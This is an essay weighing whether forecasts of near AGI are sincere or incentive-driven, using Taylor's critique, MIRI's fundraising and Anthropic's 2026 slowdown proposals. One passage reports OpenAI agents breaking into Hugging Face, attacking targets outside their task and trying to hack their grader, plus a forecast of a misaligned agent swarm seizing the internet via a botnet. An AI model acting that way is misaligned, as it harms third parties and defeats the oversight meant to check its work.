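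### Taylor's argument

Taylor first argues that people raising money for an AI project have a reason to say that AI is possible soon, because the project is worth more to funders if it is. Her main example is the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and Taylor says the European Union gave it €1.3 billion. By 2013, many people already considered it a failure.

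Warning that a rival is close to AGI can also help someone raise money to get there first. Taylor compares this to the "missile gap", the false claim that the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons than the US, which helped to justify building more American ones. She calls the claim a lie by the US Air Force. A reader objected that her reference described failed intelligence and political manipulation, which could have involved people who believed the claim.

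Short timelines and appeals for support also appear together in AI safety. In *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, Ray Arnold told readers that their timelines should probably be shorter than they had been two years earlier, and in the same list endorsed a recommendation to donate to MIRI. But Arnold mostly wanted committed people.

For her next premise, Taylor describes an unnamed AI organization that said AGI was near but kept its reasons secret. A colleague of hers called this "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it. MIRI had made its research private by default the previous November, though its *2018 Update* (2018) also said openly that its staff disagreed about timelines.

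In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor later recalled from her time at MIRI that the security rules hid the information an employee would have needed to judge whether the rules were necessary. She also had the impression that MIRI's leaders wanted her to see many AI organizations as likely to destroy the world within 20 years. In response, Soares wrote that he thought she was reporting her experience of MIRI truthfully but had misunderstood some conversations. He described two misunderstandings, neither of which was about timelines or secrecy.

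Her last premise is that AI researchers discourage criticism. When the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning couldn't reason, some researchers told him to propose an alternative, or to raise his criticism within the field instead of in the press. If only people with their own plan for AGI may criticize the current plan, the public will always hear, even from critics, that somebody has a plan for AGI.

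Taylor also says that she wasn't certain AGI was more than 20 years away, and that she didn't think most of what was going on was conscious lying. She thought that incentives had distorted people's estimates, often without their noticing. She accepted that technical arguments matter, and said that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the ones for near AGI had merit. So her conclusion depends partly on a technical judgement that she doesn't defend in the essay.

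### The replies

The most important objection was that biases also push people toward long timelines. One reader thought somebody could write an equally compelling essay about those biases, so hers shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Others suggested what such an essay might say. Many AI researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field failed to deliver what it promised, and they thought long timelines sounded more respectable. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of deep learning, had publicly said that AGI was far away. Another reader noted that researchers can get most of the benefits of hype by saying AGI is remote but narrower AI will have profound effects. This makes their work sound important without raising awkward questions about its dangers.

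Taylor had quoted Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, among the people who criticized Marcus. Lipton replied that he was considerably more skeptical about near-term AGI than Marcus was. Taylor apologized for quoting him out of context and added a link to his reply. She also added a note saying that the critics' treatment of Marcus would protect forecasts of short timelines even if the critics didn't promote such forecasts themselves.

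Taylor agreed that there is pressure to hold mainstream views, including medium-long timelines, and said that people could study it alongside the pressure she had described. But she denied that she could have written an equally compelling essay for the other side without lying. She wrote that courts hear a case even though somebody could argue the opposite, and that she couldn't prove there was no equal bias in the other direction. That is a fair defense of publishing the essay, but it doesn't show which bias is larger, and a court hears both sides before it rules. The reader who had objected suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing.

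Several readers defended secrecy. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible would once have had downsides. Somebody who expects AGI soon because two techniques would work well together faces a similar problem, since explaining the forecast would give others the idea of combining them. Skeptics don't have this problem, so the public may hear more of their arguments. Another reader proposed a compromise, in which forecasters publish their probabilities and say roughly what share of their reasons is private. Outsiders could later check the probabilities, but not the private reasons.

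Outsiders can also have little to check even when nobody is hiding anything. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that shrinking timelines put safety researchers off writing formal papers. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center explained that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel there was no time to write. One reader of Taylor's essay agreed with her about incentives, then said that they put significant probability on short timelines but wouldn't explain why, because the reasons were too complicated to convey.

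A forecast can be right even if the forecaster gains from making it. Taylor was alarmed that 73% of technology executives in a 2019 survey expected AGI within ten years. Six years later, a reader who had worried in 2019 about an AI hype cycle wrote that the "AI boosters", whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated AI. The executives' ten years aren't over, but progress since 2019 has supported their forecast much more than Taylor's doubts.

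### Three different charges

Someone who calls a short timeline a scam may mean that the forecast is false, that the forecaster doesn't believe it, or that it didn't drive the decision it is supposed to explain. Each charge can be true while the other two are false, as the table illustrates with an invented charity, Alder, which replaced doctorates with short courses. In every row, the director tells the board that AGI is eight years away, and the board ends the doctorates.

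| The only true charge | What the director believes | Why the board ends the doctorates | When AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is false | 8 years | It accepts her forecast | After 40 years |
| The forecaster is insincere | 30 years | It accepts her forecast | After 8 years |
| The forecast didn't drive the decision | 8 years | The main donor has left | After 8 years |

In the second row, the director is lying, but her forecast still causes the pivot because the board believes her. The forecast also turns out to be right. Proving that she lied would not explain why the board voted as it did.

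Taylor's evidence is mostly about the first charge. If incentives distort forecasts, we should trust those forecasts less, even when the forecasters are sincere. A contributor to the 2019 thread about MIRI's timelines described one way this might happen, suspecting that many people worried about AI had shortened their timelines because they saw leaders of the field become frightened. Similarly, when a British train is cancelled and fifty passengers are waiting, only a few can see the board that announces the new platform, and the rest follow them. All fifty sincerely believe they are going the right way, but they aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence.

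If the rumor in that thread was true, MIRI's leaders privately expected AGI much sooner than they said in public. In that case, their insincerity made AGI sound further away, whereas people who exaggerate to raise money would make it sound closer.

The third charge is the one that matters for explaining a change of strategy, and a forecaster can sometimes admit to it without embarrassment. The head of PauseAI US wants plans that don't depend on the latest forecast. She writes in *Enough about AI timelines* that, in her opinion, AGI is basically already here. She suspects that people keep discussing timelines because it feels like a game in which they can have the right answer.

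An organization's incentives affect how strong its announcement is as evidence, though they don't show that the third charge is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organization's donors like to hear that timelines are short. The organization would cite short timelines 90% of the time if they had caused its pivot and 60% of the time if they hadn't, so the announcement is only 1.5 times as likely if they were the cause. Now suppose that the donors find such talk eccentric, and the figures are 60% and 10%. The same announcement is then 6 times as likely if short timelines were the cause. We therefore need to know what an organization's donors reward.

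### MIRI's finances after its turn to policy

MIRI is a useful case because it has published what it asked donors for and what it received. In 2017, it cited its new view of timelines to donors and beat its highest fundraising target. It ran another fundraiser in 2019. Because it received large gifts in 2020 and 2021, it didn't run the next one until December 2025.

The gap includes MIRI's entire turn to policy. In 2023, the public was paying more attention to AI risk than ever before, so it was a very good time for a charity to turn alarm into donations. Instead, MIRI let its reserves fall from about $20 million in October 2023 to an expected $10 million at the end of 2025. That weighs against the idea that it adopted an urgent message because it needed money, but it isn't strong evidence. MIRI aims to keep two years of spending in reserve and had nearly three in 2023, so it might not have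 asked for money then whatever its motives were.

By late 2025, MIRI did need money. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it was $6 million short of a two-year reserve and set out to raise that amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million. MIRI told readers that the next few years might be an especially important window of opportunity, but it gave no date for superintelligence.

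According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), individuals gave about $1.8 million, and matching money brought the total to $3.4 million. It was the largest fundraiser in MIRI's history but reached only 57% of the target. Of roughly 350 donors, the 155 who had given before provided 62% of the donated funds.

Two donors then gave nearly four times as much as the whole campaign had raised. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026 to bring the fundraiser to its goal, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. When MIRI announced both gifts in June, it said its reserves had roughly tripled.

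It isn't safe to conclude from the December result that alarm doesn't pay, or from the two later gifts that it pays extremely well. MIRI didn't say why the two donors gave, and they may have been impressed by its bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, or by its policy work. Cryptocurrency prices also fit the results of the 2017 and 2025 campaigns at least as well as the message does. Prices boomed in 2017, when MIRI beat its target, and were down through much of the last quarter of 2025, when it missed. The book brought in far less than MIRI spent to produce and promote it.

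The gifts also came more than two years after the pivot. They can be evidence that the new strategy eventually attracted money, but not that anybody chose it for that reason. In its December appeal, MIRI wrote that it didn't know how many of its past funders would support the new work. This suggests its leaders saw the change as a financial risk, or at least not as a sure way to raise more money.

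Advocacy creates a less obvious incentive. In the discussion of Taylor's recollections, one reader argued that an advocacy group wants everyone to believe a problem is extremely hard, while a research group has to look for ways it might be easy. An employee of an advocacy group who found encouraging evidence might hesitate to tell the boss. Another reader replied that MIRI was a research organization and had said almost nothing in public for four years. That reply no longer holds, because MIRI now spends more on outreach than on research. But this incentive would mainly lead MIRI to exaggerate how hard alignment is, and only secondarily how soon AGI will come.

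### The price of an early date

Forecasters who predict AGI by an early date also risk having their next warning ignored if that date passes without it. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* says that a financial crash in AI might damage effective altruism's reputation by making imminent AGI seem less credible, but that it is too early to tell.

Even a careful revision can draw criticism. *AI 2027* came from forecasters who later said that their timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published it and had since become a bit longer still. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, by Internet of Bugs, cites this as proof that such people move the date and insist they are still correct. That seems unfair, because forecasters ought to change their dates when the evidence changes. But it shows why an organization might prefer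 a vague "soon" to a probability, or avoid announcing that its timelines have lengthened.

Alignment organizations have another reason for restraint. In a discussion of whether to tell the public about short timelines, one reader feared that convinced investors would rush to fund the AI race. One paper's corresponding author had worried about this before publishing on the subject, but hadn't seen it happen or even noticed a jump in chipmaker Nvidia's share price. The author admitted that the people who got in touch might not be typical.

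Because an organization can have incentives both for and against saying that timelines are short, we can't judge whether it is sincere from its interests alone. It is a good sign if the organization gives staff and donors the same numbers. MIRI included an answer of 52 years when it published its 2023 staff poll, though omitting it would have made the average more alarming. There is no public record of what MIRI told its largest donors in private.

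A dated record also helps, and skeptics can leave one too. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (2025) commits its author to a claim that anyone can check. Under the post, a reader offered bets of up to $10,000 against short timelines or their supposed consequences. Refusing such a bet proves little, because people who expect AGI to kill everyone or make money worthless would have no use for their winnings. To make the bet worthwhile for them, the skeptic would have to pay them now and collect later if the world continued as usual.

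Sincere forecasters should also be willing to give something up. OpenAI would have done so if it had clearly kept its promise of computing power. But a sacrifice is evidence of a belief about timelines only if its size depends on when AGI arrives. MIRI's leaders showed that they believed in the policy work when they risked losing donors who preferred research, but they might have believed in it whether they expected AGI in 9 years or 25. Spending its whole endowment within eight years would leave Alder in serious trouble if AGI took thirty, so it would be good evidence that Alder believed its forecast. MIRI's two-year reserve would be prudent for a charity with almost any timeline.

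## Anthropic's 2026 call for a slowdown: judging a recent case

Anthropic has had less than three months to make any sacrifices since Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and most of its internal records are private. But its leaders published three statements on the pace of AI between June and November, each asking for more than the one before.

### From an option to a demand

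In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which presents evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Anthropic also regularly tests how much faster a model can make the code that trains a small AI. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude was still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on.

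Favaro and Clark thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. They wrote that if one company stopped alone, this would mainly change which company was leading.

In September, Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow down. They would still train new models, but they would take more time to make each one safe. His plan has three steps. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

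On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei wanted to distinguish routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, from models that build their successors without humans understanding the process.

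He still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building powerful AI if it no longer believed this.

### A forecast that hardly moved

These statements describe AI progress speeding up, but none of them gives a date for AGI or mentions a change in Anthropic's forecast of it. Favaro and Clark wrote that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven months. If that continued, AI might complete tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. In September, Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since "roughly this summer". He didn't say whether it was faster than he had expected.

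Amodei's earlier forecasts suggest that his timeline may not have shortened. In January 2025, he thought AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A year later, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Semafor reported his view that powerful AI could be two years away, which would mean early 2028. The introduction to his early 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, describes him as expecting "a country of geniuses in a data center" in just a few years. These statements are too loose to compare precisely, but they don't show the date moving earlier. Someone who already expected such AI by 2027 should have expected AI research to speed up sharply by the summer of 2026, so the acceleration would have confirmed that forecast without shortening it.

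Even if the forecast hadn't changed, acting on it could have become more urgent if alignment research had fallen behind. Amodei may have reasoned this way, since he wanted to give risk prevention time to keep up.

One forecast in the September essay does seem new. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability and didn't explain how he arrived at that timeframe.

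This forecast passes the hoop test for the September call, because Amodei evidently held it when he published the essay. But it can't explain Anthropic's support for a coordinated slowdown in June, because the incident behind the forecast hadn't happened yet.

### A crowded summer

Many other things happened in 2026 that could have influenced the call.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
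| By late July | Anthropic suspends two models for several weeks to comply with export controls |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish an open letter on pacing |
| Days before the call | An Anthropic employee resigns over safety |
| Hours before the call | Bloomberg reports that Sam Altman is open to slowing down |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace |
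| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| November | Anthropic sells shares to the public |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes legislation and announces a delay in training |

The accord and the share sale came too late to have caused the call, though Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares.

Anthropic's conflicts with the government came earlier. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, the Pentagon acted after Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After these conflicts, Anthropic might well prefer predictable laws to sudden orders, whatever its AI timelines. That could help explain why Amodei wanted legislation, but it's a weaker reason to want slower progress.

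The employees' letter is a more likely influence. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that automated research might advance AI faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's and Clark's. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the letter to the recent security incident at OpenAI.

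The letter may have made a slowdown seem more feasible. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped it would establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An executive who knows that rivals' staff want to slow down has less reason to fear that a public proposal will only help those rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman was already talking about a need to slow down in late July. Amodei linked to the letter and used its phrase "pacing the frontier".

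The resignation probably mattered less. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that it came days before the essay, so it might have affected when Amodei published. But he had already supported a similar idea by signing the letter six weeks earlier.

The behavior of rivals also makes a shared cause, such as the acceleration or the break-in, more likely than one specific to Anthropic. Altman agreed with the essay within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported its direction. Supporting a proposal takes little effort, but within a few weeks several companies had begun to discuss a slowdown.

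### The opposite move in February

Earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The promise had been part of older versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense when AI was advancing rapidly and competitors were racing ahead.

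Only weeks before Anthropic loosened its commitment in February, Amodei had warned that powerful AI could be two years away. The belief that AI was advancing quickly accompanied both that change and the call for restraint in September, so this belief alone can't explain both.

Anthropic's view of acting alone explains more of the change. In February, it didn't want to promise to stop while others continued. In June, it said it would probably slow down if others did, and in September it asked them to. These positions are consistent, and asking became more practical once rivals showed some interest. But the acceleration and the break-in also happened between February and September, so we can't attribute the whole change to the rivals' interest.

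### Who would benefit?

In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company had just had two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first public sale of shares.

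A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would help a leading company keep its lead. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Anthropic had much the same incentive in June, when Fortune (2026) noted that it was raising the idea of a pause while preparing to go public. Its commercial position better explains why it prefers coordination to stopping alone than why it demanded more in September.

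Anthropic's reputation for safety also helps it recruit. Amodei wrote in November that many people had joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down. A call for caution could therefore help Anthropic hire even if AGI were decades away.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November proposal "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as arguing that large labs can easily absorb the fixed costs of complying, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that businesses making many small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen replied that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that anyone can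 download and modify. The proposed waiting period would apply only to much stronger frontier models, so it shouldn't affect the businesses Sacks describes, although other parts of the law might.

Some critics who want regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors, and Karpf objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November proposal partly answers this objection because it would legally require such evaluators.

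Two details of the proposal weigh against regulatory capture as its motive. Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he didn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably have asked for a single national standard and less liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both of Amodei's positions, although he considers even Anthropic's best safety practices woefully inadequate. Sacks could still be right that the law would favor large companies, even if Amodei sincerely wants to prevent a disaster.

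The call also carried political risks. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. In late October, Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reported that lawmakers and the White House saw AI leaders as a political liability. Anthropic had already been in conflict with the government that year, so it had some reason to stay quiet. But the risk may have been smaller by the time of the second essay. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift, which may help explain why Amodei proposed a law then.

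### What Anthropic has done

By the end of November, Anthropic had changed its own model development as well as its advocacy. It postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

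The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. In October, it agreed to let METR, an AI safety nonprofit, assess its models and safety practices. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to improve later ones.

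Moving staff and postponing training is a bigger sacrifice than publishing an essay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is hard to measure from outside how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose a fake pause. A third thought that OpenAI had slowed down by about as much because of its own safety problems, in which case Anthropic may have lost little ground.

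The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström calculates how long such waits might delay a point of no return, assuming that it is six Claude generations away and that nobody makes progress during the waits.

| Wait after each new model | Time gained over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's promise) | 84 days |
| 60 days | 360 days |
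| 90 days | 540 days |

Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On these generous assumptions, the proposed law would provide about 12 to 18 months, while Anthropic's own wait would provide less than three months. The real gains would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay for as long as it can, whatever its competitors do. A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with rough probabilities. If AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% if another company does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The argument depends on trusting Anthropic more than its rivals, but someone who accepts it could be very worried and still support only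 a short unilateral delay. A company that wanted credit for caution without giving up much might also choose 14 days, so the short wait is weak evidence of what Amodei believes.

The delay in training also doesn't point to a particular forecast. Amodei said it was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. He said no incident had caused the delay. Better security would be worthwhile on almost any timeline, although it would be more urgent for someone who expected dangerous capabilities within a year.

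### A provisional judgement

Amodei's expectation that AI agents would soon be much more dangerous probably influenced the September call. The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so on its own it was mainly a reason for better security. Amodei needed a forecast of rapid progress to turn it into an argument for slowing the whole industry. But there is little sign that his expected date for AGI had moved, and the growing interest at other companies may have affected the timing of the call just as much.

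Private documents could change this judgement. If Amodei had drafted the same call in June, neither the break-in nor his forecast of what a similar swarm could do would explain it. If a forecast dated August had moved the arrival of dangerous capabilities from 2029 to 2027, and a discussion of how to respond had followed, timelines would be a much stronger explanation. The company's computing records for November and December could show whether delaying training was a real sacrifice.

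Anthropic's next decisions will also be evidence of its reasons for the delay. Amodei has said that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with safety and security in January. Extending it while a rival was pulling ahead would be a greater sacrifice, and therefore better evidence of his concern, than the first six weeks were. Changes in the length of the delay could be evidence too. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that acceleration is the reason for the delay, Anthropic should consider lengthening it when the figure rises and shortening it when the figure falls.
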